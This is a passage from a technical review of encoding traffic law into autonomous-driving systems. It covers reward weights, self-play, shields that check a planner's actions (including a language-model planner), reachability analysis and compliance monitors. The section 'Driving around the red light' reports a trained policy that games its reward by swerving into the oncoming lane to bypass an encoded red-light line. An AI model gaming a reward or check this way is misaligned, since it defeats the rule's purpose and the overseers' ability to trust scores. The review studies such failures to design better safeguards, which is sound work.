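The same program, with the same predicates, thresholds and projection, scored the model in both training and testing. If the vision-language model fails to detect a pedestrian, the program does not apply the priority rule, and a car that drives on is not penalised in either phase. The 97.6% therefore measures compliance as judged by this program, which may differ from compliance with the Highway Code.

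The results on icy roads show why this matters. Dagda and colleagues say they recorded the training data in clear and rainy weather, and they do not mention ice. The vision-language model may have mistaken wet roads for icy ones. If so, the jump from 43.6% to 100% shows that the car learned to slow down whenever the model made this mistake. Even if the ice was real, the projection ignores tyre slip, which is the main reason to drive slowly on ice.

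The study gives no accuracy figure for the predicates. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication of how well such models judge traffic law. It tested several models on whether a planned path would run a red light or cross a solid line. Without special training, the models gave the expected answer in 59% to 81% of cases. A small model trained for the task reached 97.6%, but the reference answers came from a larger vision-language model, so this figure measures agreement between two models that could share the same mistakes.

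Dagda and colleagues could have checked the finished model better by grading it with CARLA's own data on pedestrian positions and weather instead of the predicates. They also tested on recorded images, so the model's actions never affected the next image. A candidate passes the priority check if it starts to slow down as required, but the test does not show whether the car would have stopped before the crossing. The researchers plan to let the model drive in the simulator.

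### Setting weights by hand

Most reward functions also have to balance rules against progress and comfort. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MTA-RL*, a different team from the one behind DriveReward, publish a complete set of weights for city driving in CARLA. Some of the rewards are one-off events:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Running a red light or stop sign | −100 |
| Hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | −100 |
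| Leaving the lane or road | −50 |
| No progress for 50 steps | −50 |
| Reaching the destination | +100 |

A large penalty at the stop line alone would make learning slow, because the car would receive it only after breaking the rule. The reward function therefore also includes a penalty at every step that grows with the car's speed and its closeness to the line. If this penalty takes effect 20 m before the line, a car 5 m away at half the maximum speed loses 1.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.68 per step. A car that stops within 2 m of the line gains up to 1.5 per step.

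The effective penalty for running a red light is larger than the value in the table, because a violation also ends the episode. A car that drives well receives about 1.85 per step for lane keeping and speed. Later rewards are discounted by 1% per step, so a car that runs a red light loses up to 185 in future reward on top of the listed penalty.

Chen and colleagues penalize running a red light as heavily as hitting a pedestrian. They chose the penalty weights in trials for the best balance between driving objectives. The weights were not meant to interpret the law, and the equal penalty is hard to defend as a reading of it. A legal reviewer would have to examine the ratios between the weights, since these determine which rule the car breaks when it cannot keep them all.

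Scores can also be multiplied instead of added. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a reward that multiplies six scores between 0 and 1 for safety, compliance and comfort, and has separate penalties for serious safety events. If five scores are perfect and one is 0, the product is 0, whereas the average would still be 0.83, so good scores on other criteria cannot make up for a complete failure on one. However, once one score is 0, improving the others does not raise the product, so it does not reward the car for limiting the rest of the damage.

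### Learning when an exception applies

Fixed weights cannot express that a rule has exceptions in some situations. Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) worked on this problem in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, partly with funding from KI Wissen. They again used the case of a blocked lane beside a solid line and built 1,000 scenarios for it in CARLA.

The reward contains three rules: avoid collisions, stay in the lane and stay on the road. Each normally has a coefficient of 1, but when the car approaches an obstacle, the coefficients for staying in the lane and on the road drop to 0.1. The penalty for leaving the lane grows with the distance driven outside it. At one point per metre, for example, the penalty for driving 30 m in the other lane is normally 30 points, but only 3 when the coefficient is 0.1. A car that gets past the obstacle receives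 60 points if it returns to its lane and 10 if it finishes in the wrong lane.

A small remaining penalty is useful because it gives the car a reason to return promptly. But the exception is wider than the law, because the car could also leave the road and pass the obstacle on the pavement for the same small penalty. None of the three rules requires the oncoming lane to be clear, so the car has to learn this from the collision penalty. The paper cites a website about driving licences for the exception, rather than the StVO.

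Training began with ordinary driving and then moved to the blocked-lane scenarios. Versions that controlled steering and acceleration directly failed, whether or not the reward included the exception. A version that chose whole trajectories did much better, and adding the exception brought a smaller further improvement. In most of the remaining failures, the car returned to its lane too early.

The simulator signalled to the training program when an obstacle was ahead, so the experiment does not show that a car can recognise the exception itself. If a program had to detect the obstacle and did so incorrectly, the reward would use the lower coefficients in the wrong situations throughout training, and the score would not show the error.

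### Self-play with a few penalties

Writing rules and exceptions one by one is slow, and some recent results suggest that much of this work may be unnecessary. In self-play, copies of the same policy control many or all of the vehicles in a simulator and learn from their encounters. The reward typically penalizes only a few things, such as collisions, leaving the road and crossing a red light. The best-known example is Gigaflow, a 2025 system that is small by current standards, with about six million parameters. On CARLA's standard test routes, it ran almost no red lights or stop signs.

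Other large-scale training provides indirect support. For *DriveZero*, Xiaomi trained a driving policy from scratch in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, for about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. In simulations based on the nuPlan recordings, the policy scored higher than a replay of the human drivers. In the fairest comparison, where all other vehicles also move as recorded, it scored 95.2, 90.0 and 94.5 on three sets of scenarios, against 93.5, 86.0 and 94.0 for the replay. By default the policy controlled only one car, and adding self-play helped little. Xiaomi attributes the small benefit to the test, in which a simple car-following program drives the other vehicles.

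*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) used self-play to train planners that work from camera images. The reward weights varied between vehicles, so cautious and aggressive drivers met in the same scene. Performance kept improving with more simulated experience, while a model trained by imitation levelled off.

However, their own driving score only counts completed routes, collisions and leaving the road, so a car could run every red light and still get full marks if it didn't hit anything. NAVSIM-v2, another benchmark they used, does include traffic lights. The planner trained by self-play obeyed them in 99.8% of cases in the first stage and 98.9% in the second, compared with 100% and 98.6% for the same planner trained by imitation. Self-play raised the overall score from 48.3 to 50.1, but not because the car obeyed traffic lights more often.

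Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, looked directly at which traffic rules a policy picks up. They trained on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to deploy the result. Their reward penalised crossing a red light but did not mention priority at stop lines or pedestrians' right to cross. They then placed the finished policy in constructed scenes:

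| Situation | What the policy did |
|---|---|
| Turning after starting in the wrong lane | Changed lanes before the turn in 127 of 128 scenes |
| Meeting a vehicle from a side road with a stop line | No collisions in 63 scenes, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% |
| Pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk | Stopped in 39% |
| Pedestrian walking over a crosswalk | Stopped in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, drove across in front in 15% |

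The policy learned to avoid collisions and reach its destination, but not who has priority. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one of the 63 scenes. This is to be expected when every driver is a copy of the same policy, because any shared convention works. But on a real road, a human driver coming from the side road would expect the car on the main road to keep going.

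More simulated driving also would not teach the policy other duties that require more than avoiding contact, such as keeping the minimum gap to cyclists. Simple penalties may be enough for rules whose violation usually leads to a crash. For other rules, the developer still has to write the rule into the reward or supply examples of people following it.

Scale may nevertheless explain part of the gap between the Tartu policy and Gigaflow. Sisask and colleagues used models a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and tested them on maps unlike the one used for training. They propose training larger models for longer and explicitly aligning them with the traffic code.

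### Driving around the red light

The Tartu simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. The policy loses points if the car touches the line while it is red. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy learned to swerve into that lane and drive around the line into the junction on red. Researchers call this reward hacking because the policy scores well by satisfying the encoded rule while defeating its purpose.

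Under the published reward, this scores higher than waiting. With the weights used in the test, the car loses 1 point for crossing the red line. Each waypoint on the route earns 0.25 points, and waypoints are about five seconds apart, so the car loses roughly 0.5 points by waiting ten seconds at a light. It should therefore wait rather than cross the line. In the oncoming lane, it loses up to 0.025 points per tenth of a second for facing the wrong way. A one-second detour, which breaks two traffic rules, therefore loses at most 0.25 points, about half as much as waiting.

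The training reward could not reveal this because it recorded no red-light violations, but CARLA did because it defines them differently. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 violations that CARLA reported. In about 16% of them, the policy had bypassed the stop line. In the other 84%, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red but was not yet fully inside the junction, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training reward does not.

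Most of the disagreements were therefore about the definition of running a red light, and a lawyer would have to decide which definition matches Estonian law. A separate evaluator is useful even when it is wrong, because each disagreement gives someone a specific case to check. But it has to differ from the reward where the reward is wrong, since a second program that used the same coloured lines would also have missed the detour.

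Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through the junction on red, which would make the detour pointless. Other gaps are harder to close, and they have not yet found a general way to determine whether a vehicle yielded at a stop line. The Munich intersection rules contain one definition of giving way, but it depends on thresholds such as half a second between two vehicles. A policy trained with that definition could learn to always enter 0.51 seconds after the other vehicle has left.

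Once the developer closes a gap by adding the CARLA definition that revealed it to the reward, the policy is also trained to satisfy that definition, so a good result on it is weaker evidence of lawful driving. The developer then needs another evaluator, preferably one written from the statute by people who have not seen the reward.

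## Enforcing rules on the vehicle's actions

Even a well-trained planner can propose an unlawful action in an unfamiliar scene, so developers can add a shield to check each action before the car carries it out. The shield needs only the planner's output, so the planner can be a small neural network or a large language model.

Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) surveys 47 studies that aim for hard safety guarantees during and after training. The methods rely on a safety function φ(s, a), which is 1 if a program has verified that action a is safe in state s and 0 otherwise. The function may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. An action passes only if every state it could lead to has at least one safe action, so a car that starts in a safe state can always continue safely.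 For traffic law, "safe" includes obeying the formalised rules.

The shield therefore has to check an overtaking manoeuvre early. A car passing a cyclist at a distance of 1.4 m in a German town has already broken the rule, even if the shield then corrects its path.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Suppose a planner can choose between five manoeuvres behind a cyclist and prefers to pass at 1.4 m. The table shows how masking changes its choice when the law requires 1.5 m:

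| Manoeuvre | Planner's probability | Lawful? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at 1.2 m | 10% | no | 0% |
| Pass at 1.4 m | 50% | no | 0% |
| Pass at 1.6 m | 20% | yes | 50% |
| Pass at 1.8 m | 10% | yes | 25% |
| Stay behind | 10% | yes | 25% |

Masking removes the forbidden manoeuvres before the planner chooses and scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. The program has to check every manoeuvre in advance, which is easy with five but hard if the planner can choose any gap. Krasowski and colleagues found no existing masking method for continuous actions and proposed a simple one, which requires the permitted range and the full range to have the same centre. If the planner can choose any gap from 0.5 m to 2.5 m, the only range centred on 1.5 m that contains no unlawful gaps is the single value 1.5 m.

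With replacement, the planner chooses freely and the shield swaps a forbidden action for a permitted one. The shield can pick a permitted action at random, which helps a planner explore in a simulator, but on the road random choices might make the car start to pass and then drop back at the next check. The shield can instead use a fail-safe action, here staying behind, but the car then follows the cyclist even when it could legally pass at 1.6 m. In a third version, the planner ranks its options and the shield executes the highest-ranked permitted one, which in this example is the pass at 1.6 m.

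Projection picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one. For a planned gap of 1.4 m, it finds the gap g that minimises |g − 1.4| subject to g ≥ 1.5, which is exactly 1.5 m. This changes the plan as little as possible but leaves no margin for measurement error, so a car whose measurements can be 10 cm off needs the constraint g ≥ 1.6. Krasowski and colleagues found that projecting actions to the edge of the permitted set often leaves few permitted actions in the next step. Small numerical errors can make the problem unsolvable.

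### When the car can only stay behind

Oncoming traffic can make it impossible to pass a cyclist lawfully. Suppose the lane is 4.5 m wide, the cyclist's handlebar reaches 1.1 m into it and the car is 2 m wide. The car just fits into its lane if it leaves a gap of 1.4 m. If it leaves the required 1.5 m, it extends 10 cm over the centre line, which a second rule forbids while a vehicle is approaching, so the car can satisfy both rules only by staying behind the cyclist.

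Masking then raises the probability of staying behind from 10% to 100%. Replacement gives the same result whether the shield uses the fail-safe action or picks from the permitted ones, since only one permitted action is left. Projection is more difficult. If the program can only move the car sideways, it finds no solution. If it can also change the speed, an engineer has to decide how much braking is equivalent to 10 cm of sideways movement, because otherwise "closest" is undefined. Krasowski and colleagues suggest switching to a fail-safe controller when projection finds no solution.

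The car also needs enough room to slow down and stay behind the cyclist. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the cyclist at 18 km/h, the gap between them shrinks by 8.9 m every second. Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs a gap of 9.9 m to match the cyclist's speed. If the shield rejects the pass only when the car is 5 m away, the car has to brake at 7.9 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

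Several research teams have built masks for driving. *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) combines masks for vehicle kinematics, traffic rules and safety in a merging policy. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes two later examples. Guo and colleagues masked illegal turns and actions that would exceed the speed limit. Krasowski and others masked lane changes that could lead to a collision, and switched to adaptive cruise control if no safe action remained. Their policy avoided all collisions in tests on the highD motorway recordings. A speed limit is easy to check because it depends only on the car and the road, but checking a lane change or a pass also requires predicting where other road users could be a few seconds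 later.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes a vehicle's possible futures together, as sets of states. A program that simulated many futures one by one might miss the one that matters. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and can accelerate or brake at up to 6 m/s². After one second, it will be 7–13 m further along the road. If the planned manoeuvre requires it to brake at 0.2 m/s² or more, the range shrinks to 7–9.9 m.

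The program then removes every state in which the car would collide or break a rule. If the vehicle ahead will be at 20 m and the rule requires a gap of 12 m, only the positions between 7 m and 8 m remain. The program repeats this for each time step. If the set becomes empty at any step, the car cannot carry out the manoeuvre lawfully.

The result depends on how the program predicts the movements of other road users. It can assume that each one follows its most likely path, or it can use a set-based prediction, which covers every movement that physics and certain assumed rules allow. Assuming the most likely path leaves the car more room but fails if the vehicle ahead unexpectedly brakes hard.

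Programs can rarely compute these sets exactly, so they use slightly larger ones. This is harmless when the program checks that everything that could happen is permitted, because a larger set only makes the check stricter. It matters more when the program checks whether any lawful option remains, because the larger set may contain only states that the car cannot reach. If the larger set is empty, however, there is no lawful option.

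### SanDRA

SanDRA, a system from the Technical University of Munich, uses reachability analysis to check driving manoeuvres that a language model suggests. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, describe four steps:

1. A program describes the road, the car's motion and nearby vehicles in words.
2. The language model returns a ranked list of manoeuvres, three in most tests. Each combines a speed action (accelerate, keep speed, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (stay, move left or move right).
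3. Another program translates each manoeuvre into temporal logic. "Accelerate", for example, becomes G(a > 0.2 m/s²). It can add the Munich formulas for following distance, unnecessary braking and speed limits.
4. Reachability analysis tests the manoeuvres in order, and the car carries out the first one whose set never becomes empty. If all of them fail, it follows a fail-safe trajectory that the system computes in parallel.

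In one test scene, the car was approaching a junction with traffic lights at 28 km/h, and the user had asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o first suggested accelerating into the right-hand lane, but the reachable set became empty after 2.4 seconds because the vehicle ahead would have occupied all the remaining space. The second suggestion, changing lanes at constant speed, also failed. The third, slowing down in the current lane, was collision-free under the set-based prediction.

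With the three traffic rules added, this manoeuvre failed as well. The car was going too fast to restore a safe following distance without breaking the rule against unnecessary braking, so it made a fail-safe stop. In SanDRA's version of the braking rule, a fail-safe action counts as a justification, so the stop is lawful by definition. A lawyer would have to decide whether following too closely gives a driver the "compelling reason" that the StVO requires for hard braking.

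Lin and colleagues then tested 800 urban scenes from recorded traffic. On average, at least one of GPT-4o's three suggestions was safe in 99.8% of the scenes. The team left traffic rules out of the test on the grounds that many human drivers break them, so this figure does not measure compliance.

Lin and colleagues included the rules in a second test, which ran in a motorway simulator. They compared SanDRA with DiLu, another driving system based on a language model, using ten traffic scenes per setting and running each scene three times. The table shows the results for dense traffic on four lanes. Each run lasted up to 30 steps, and the distances include only runs without a collision.

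| System | Runs without a collision | Steps without a collision or violation | Distance | Fail-safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | 94.8 m | – |
| SanDRA, most likely paths | 73.3% | 10.9 | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| SanDRA, most likely paths and traffic rules | 96.7% | 19.9 | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction | 100% | 14.1 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction and traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

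Set-based prediction prevented all collisions, and the traffic rules raised the number of compliant steps from 14.1 to 20.9. But even in the best version, the car broke a rule in almost a third of the steps. Most scenes started with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so it had to brake before it could comply. The traffic rules also cut the distance travelled by about a fifth and made the car use fail-safe actions more than three times as often.

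The check took 0.033 seconds on average, although Lin and colleagues measured this without the traffic rules. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds per decision, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 77 m, and a small local language model took 0.67 seconds. Checking all 12 combinations of speed and lane actions was faster than waiting for either model, so a language model is useful mainly for ranking the safe manoeuvres, for instance to follow a passenger's request.

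### Repairing a planned trajectory

A planned trajectory may be lawful for several seconds and break a rule only near the end. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) repairs such a trajectory by keeping the first part and changing only the rest. Discarding the whole trajectory and planning again takes time, and frequent changes of plan can confuse other drivers.

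The method first computes the time to violation, the moment the trajectory breaks the rule. It then searches for the time to comply, the last moment before the violation from which the car can still follow a lawful trajectory. The repaired trajectory branches off from the original at that moment.

Suppose the car is 30 m behind the cyclist, at the same speeds as before, and plans to pass at 1.4 m. It would draw level with the rear wheel after 3.4 seconds, which is the time to violation. Moving 10 cm further to the left takes about 0.6 seconds at a gentle sideways acceleration of 1 m/s². If the oncoming lane is clear, the car can keep its plan for 2.7 seconds before moving over. If a vehicle is approaching, the car has to brake instead, and at 4 m/s² it must start within 2.3 seconds.

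The car can comply with the rule either by staying behind or by leaving 1.5 m when it overtakes. A solver picks one of these repairs, using robustness to decide which to try first, and reachability analysis determines whether the car can achieve it. With oncoming traffic, the car cannot leave 1.5 m, so the solver tries staying behind. An optimisation program then computes a trajectory within the remaining reachable set.

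Branching off late reduces the number of constraints and gives the car more time to respond to hazards, and designers of safety systems generally prefer to intervene as late as possible. But the car then has to brake harder. In the example, it could avoid the cyclist by braking at only 1.3 m/s² if it started immediately. Waiting also uses up the margin the car would need if the cyclist slowed down or the road were slippery.

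Lin and colleagues tested the method in simulators and on a real car. It made the car stop before a stop line for the time the rule specifies. *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (Ma and Yu, 2023) reports that an earlier system, which corrected violations on motorways, raised overall compliance from 13.85% to 84.46% and reduced "active" violations to zero. Other drivers presumably caused the remaining violations, for example by cutting in.

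### What a guarantee covers

A formal guarantee for a shield is a conditional statement. If certain assumptions hold, the car will not break the formula within the period the program checks, or for longer if it always has a fail-safe trajectory. For the gap to cyclists, each assumption can fail in an ordinary way:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Perception detects all relevant road users and measures them within a stated error | The camera misses the cyclist, so the shield does not apply the rule |
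| The car moves as the model predicts | It brakes more weakly on wet leaves and cannot stay behind |
| Other road users stay within the predicted movements | The cyclist swerves half a metre around a pothole |
| The car starts in a state with a lawful action | The cyclist rides out of a driveway just in front of it |
| The formula matches the law | An engineer entered 1.0 m instead of 1.5 m |

Developers often limit the guarantee to violations that the car causes. If another driver cuts in and leaves too small a gap, for example, the car is not at fault.

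The last assumption is particularly doubtful when a program derives the rules from recorded driving. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) used a program to derive a formula from the nuPlan recordings. The formula includes a rule to stop at red lights, minimum distances to other vehicles and speed limits for different lanes. It was used to shield a vision-language model, without retraining, on the driving benchmark Bench2Drive. The shield reduced collisions from 14 to 4 and total infractions from 20 to 7. If the totals include collisions, other infractions fell from 6 to 3.

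These results are useful, but the guarantee covers only the derived formula, which may reflect the recorded drivers' bad habits. The shield also intervenes only when a pedestrian or vehicle is nearby, so it would not stop the car from running a red light at an empty junction. When it intervenes, it chooses the action with the highest robustness. If every available action breaks the formula, the chosen action is the least serious violation, and the guarantee no longer holds.

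Most shields also assume that engineers know how the surroundings respond to the car's actions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates these responses from samples and allows for sampling error. If no cyclist swerves in 300 observed passes, the true probability could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. The shield uses the worst value in this range, because the observed rate of zero would make it too permissive. It guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that the probability of breaking the formula stays below a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.1% per pass, a fleet that made 1,000 passes a day could still break the rule about once a day.

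### Wrong inputs, caution and computing time

Perception errors can also make a shield intervene when it should not. If the car detects a red light that is not there, the shield can make the car brake hard even though the planner was driving correctly. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that a provably safe vehicle also needs verified perception. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a partial remedy, comparing camera and lidar data to correct false and missed detections before a verifier checks the trajectory. This can catch an error that affects one sensor, but it is less likely to help if both sensors miss the same object.

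A shield that allows for every possible movement can also be too cautious. Suppose it looks three seconds ahead and assumes a cyclist can move sideways at 1 m/s. The cyclist could then come 3 m closer, so the car would need to plan a gap of 4.5 m to guarantee 1.5 m. With the handlebar 1.1 m from the kerb and a car 2 m wide, this takes 7.6 m of road, more than the full width of many two-lane streets. The car would never pass a cyclist there, even with no oncoming traffic.

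Engineers can avoid this by assuming that the cyclist sways by no more than, say, 0.2 m. The vehicle can then pass, but the guarantee no longer covers a cyclist who swerves around a pothole. Someone has to decide which movements a lawful driver must expect, and the Düsseldorf ruling on the space in which a cyclist sways offers a starting point.

Computing time limits what a shield can check. Krasowski and colleagues note that one exact form of reachability analysis is impractical for systems with more than four state variables, and a vehicle's two position coordinates, speed and direction already make four. A shield also needs a fallback for when a calculation takes too long. SanDRA's fail-safe trajectory can also be used for this, for example if the language model does not respond in time.

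### Training with a shield

Developers can add a shield after training or use it from the start. Krasowski and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded training on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a small drone steady despite random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms and repeated each experiment ten times.

Unshielded training produced safety violations in both tasks, even after performance had stopped improving, while the shielded versions produced none. The shielded versions also performed better at first and learned about as fast or faster, probably because they had fewer actions to explore. On the drone task, replacement earned a higher average reward than projection or masking.

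The results show that a shield does not necessarily slow learning, but they are weak evidence about driving. The permitted states in these tasks stayed the same, so the researchers could compute them in advance. On a road, the permitted states change whenever another vehicle moves. Krasowski and colleagues point out that few studies have dealt with requirements as complex as traffic rules.

A shield can also prevent training from correcting a planner's mistakes. Suppose the planner proposes a pass at 1.4 m, the shield changes it to 1.5 m, and the training program rewards the planner for the lawful pass. The reward then reinforces the unlawful proposal. Training can instead credit the reward to the corrected action, but this made replacement perform worse in the experiments.

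Subtracting a penalty whenever the shield intervened worked best. On the drone task, it gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and the versions with the penalty outperformed unshielded training on average. A small constant penalty was enough. With projection, the penalty can grow with the size of the correction, so a planned gap of 1.2 m incurs a larger penalty than one of 1.4 m.

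Developers should record how often the shield corrects the planner and also test the planner in a simulator with the shield switched off. If the planner chooses to pass a cyclist at 1.4 m and relies on the shield to increase the distance to 1.5 m, the vehicle will pass at 1.4 m when the cyclist is missing from the shield's object list. A planner that has learned to keep 1.5 m directly from camera images may still leave enough room.

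## Testing and monitoring legal compliance

After training a planner and adding a shield, a developer still needs evidence that the finished car obeys the law. Formalised rules can provide some of this evidence because a program can check any drive, simulated or real, against them. Before release, developers can search simulations for violations or check a model of the planner exhaustively. On the road, a monitor can report violations as they happen.

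### Searching for violations in simulation

Many simulation tests only check whether the car reaches its destination without a collision or a near miss. A car that runs every red light at empty junctions can pass such a test. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) used traffic law as the standard instead. They translated 24 Chinese traffic rules into a language based on signal temporal logic and tested two versions of Apollo, Baidu's driving system, against them.

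LawBreaker first lists the different ways to break each rule. On a yellow light, for example, a car on the stop line has to drive on and a car further back has to stop, so a car can either hesitate on the line or rush through from behind it. Sun and colleagues counted 82 possible violations across all the rules they could test. The program then searches for them in four steps:

1. It runs 20 random scenes.
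2. For each violation it has not found yet, it uses robustness to measure how close each run came.
3. It takes the closest runs, changes details such as the positions, speeds and types of other vehicles, and mixes features of different runs.
4. It repeats this for 20 generations, 420 runs in total.

Suppose the car passes a cyclist at 1.9 m in one run and at 1.6 m in another. The program modifies the second run, perhaps by moving a parked van closer to the lane, until the car passes at less than 1.5 m.

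Apollo broke 14 of the 24 rules, and 173 of the generated tests ended in an accident. The table shows how many of the 82 violations the search found, averaged over four attempts, compared with the same number of random scenes:

| Scene | Apollo 6.0, search | Apollo 6.0, random | Apollo 5.0, search | Apollo 5.0, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction with traffic lights | 25.0 | 21.25 | 23.5 | 21.25 |
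| Slow and stationary vehicles ahead | 25.0 | 20.25 | 16.25 | 14.75 |
| Junction on a two-way road | 23.5 | 18.75 | 24.5 | 23.75 |

The search did slightly better than chance in every scene. The newer version of Apollo broke two more rules than the older one and had more accidents. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to the deep learning model in the newer version's decision process, where the older version used a conventional program. The two versions probably differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence against learned planners.

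Some of the violations also depend on how the researchers formalised the law. Article 38 allows vehicles to pass on green. The formula requires the car to start moving within two time steps if nobody with priority is in the way, which turns a permission into a duty. Apollo violated this formula by standing still. Another provision may forbid that, but a lawyer would have to confirm that it breaks Article 38.

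A search like this can prove that a violation is possible by producing a recording that engineers can replay, but it cannot rule out the violations it does not find. When LawBreaker found 25 of the 82 violations, Apollo may have obeyed the rules behind the other 57, the scene may not have allowed them, or the search may have missed them. The test did not cover perception errors, because the simulator gave Apollo the exact positions of other road users. Sun and colleagues also could not test many rules they had formalised. For instance, the simulator had no arrow signals, and Apollo had no sensor to tell whether its doors were closed.

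### Estimating how often a rare violation occurs

Regulators and insurers also need to know how often violations happen. If a car breaks a rule once in a million lane changes, a developer has to simulate about ten million lane changes to observe ten violations. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) reduces this effort by concentrating on simulations that are already close to a violation.

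In an idealised version of splitting, the developer runs 1,000 simulations and keeps the 100 with the lowest robustness. New simulations then branch off from the points where these came closest to a violation, and the developer again keeps the worst tenth. If it takes six such rounds to reach violations, the estimated probability of a violation is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the estimate has required about 6,000 partial simulations.

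The experiments covered four motorway rules, on following distance, unnecessary braking, driving too slowly and passing on the right. Each simulated lane change lasted four seconds. Splitting gave more accurate estimates than the comparison methods and needed fewer simulations. However, the estimates apply only to the simulated traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the real violation rate could be much higher.

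### Generating scenes from a rule

Random traffic may never trigger the rule that a developer wants to test. For example, a car that never meets a cyclist shows no violations of the rule on passing cyclists. The developer can avoid this problem by building scenes that satisfy the "if" part of the rule's formula.

To test the gap to cyclists, the generator would place a slow cyclist ahead of the car and vary whether the road is in a built-up area and whether the junction exception applies. It cannot set the gap, which depends on how the car drives, but it can set the road width. For the car and cyclist in the earlier examples, a lawful pass in a town needs a width of 4.6 m, so the most informative scenes are slightly wider or narrower. At 4.7 m the car may pass, but at 4.5 m, with a solid centre line on its left, it has to stay behind.

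Scenes generated from a formula share its mistakes. If the engineer forgot the exception for junctions, nothing in the formula makes the generator create a junction. The developer therefore also needs scenes from other sources, such as court decisions and recorded incidents.

### Model checking a behaviour planner

Model checking examines every situation that can arise in a simplified model of the planner and its surroundings. Manas and colleagues cite König and colleagues, who used this method to check an automated vehicle's decisions against formalised traffic rules.

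A behaviour planner might have three modes (follow the cyclist, pass, return to the lane) and start to pass when the oncoming lane is clear. The rule is that the car must never be in the oncoming lane while a vehicle is approaching. The model checker starts in "follow" with a clear lane, moves to "pass", and then tries every possible next event. One of these events, the arrival of an oncoming vehicle, breaks the rule, and the checker prints the steps that led to the violation. The engineer can correct the planner so that it passes only if the lane is clear for long enough to finish the manoeuvre, and run the check again.

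If the checker finds no violation, none exists in the model. No number of successful simulations can guarantee this, but the real car can still break the rule if the model leaves something out. For example, an oncoming driver may be faster than the model allows, or the trajectory planner may execute a permitted "pass" at 1.4 m. The model also has to stay small, because the number of possible states grows quickly with the number of vehicles. If each surrounding vehicle can be in 100 combinations of position and speed, five vehicles together can be in ten billion.

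A neural network that outputs steering and acceleration directly has no short list of modes to check. Manas and colleagues describe a method by Manginas and colleagues that instead tracks a whole range of inputs through a perception network and the logical rules applied to its output, to test whether small changes to an image could alter the conclusion. An exact answer takes too much computation for large systems, so the method approximates and can fail to confirm that a reliable network is reliable.

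### A monitor for six Chinese rules

*Knowledge-Based Monitoring for Checking Law and Regulation Compliance* argues that vehicles can interact with their surroundings in too many ways to test beforehand, so compliance checks have to continue during operation. In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a monitor that does this for six provisions, which cover motorway speeds, following distance, lane changes, driving on lane markings, traffic lights and left turns.

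Each rule has a trigger and a judgement. The lane-marking rule, for example, becomes active when the car touches a marking, and the monitor reports a violation if the car is still on it after six seconds. Rules without an active trigger need no further computation. The provisions contain several vague phrases, which the researchers concretised with drone recordings of Chinese traffic:

| Duty | Threshold in the monitor |
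|---|---|
| Not driving on the line between lanes | At most 6 s on the line |
| Not impeding the vehicle ahead when changing lanes | More than 1.8 s to a collision at the start |
| Not impeding the vehicle behind in the new lane | More than 13.6 m if both are equally fast, rising to 50 m if it is much faster |
| Not interfering with oncoming traffic when turning left | More than 3.4 s between the two vehicles' arrival times at the crossing point |

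The six-second threshold is based on how people drive, since 99% of recorded lane changes took less time on the line. Yu and colleagues based the last two thresholds on the effect on others. They counted a lane change as interference if, for instance, the driver behind braked harder than 0.7 m/s². This seems a better basis for a legal threshold than frequency, because the law forbids impeding others, however common it is. But braking also depends on how cautious the driver behind is, so this criterion may flag lane changes that impeded nobody and miss some that did.

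Because drivers react so differently, no threshold separates the cases cleanly. The table shows the errors that Yu and colleagues accepted:

| Rule | False-positive rate | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the vehicle behind | 24% | 160 | 8 |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 6% | 9 | 42 |

The lane-change figures come from 767 recorded manoeuvres, in which 33 drivers were clearly disturbed. If those 33 cases are the true violations, the monitor found 25 of them and raised 160 false alarms, so about one alarm in seven was correct. Alarms this unreliable would be a poor basis for penalties, but they may be good enough for selecting recordings for a person to review. The rates also measure agreement with the researchers' definition of interference, not with a lawyer's judgement.

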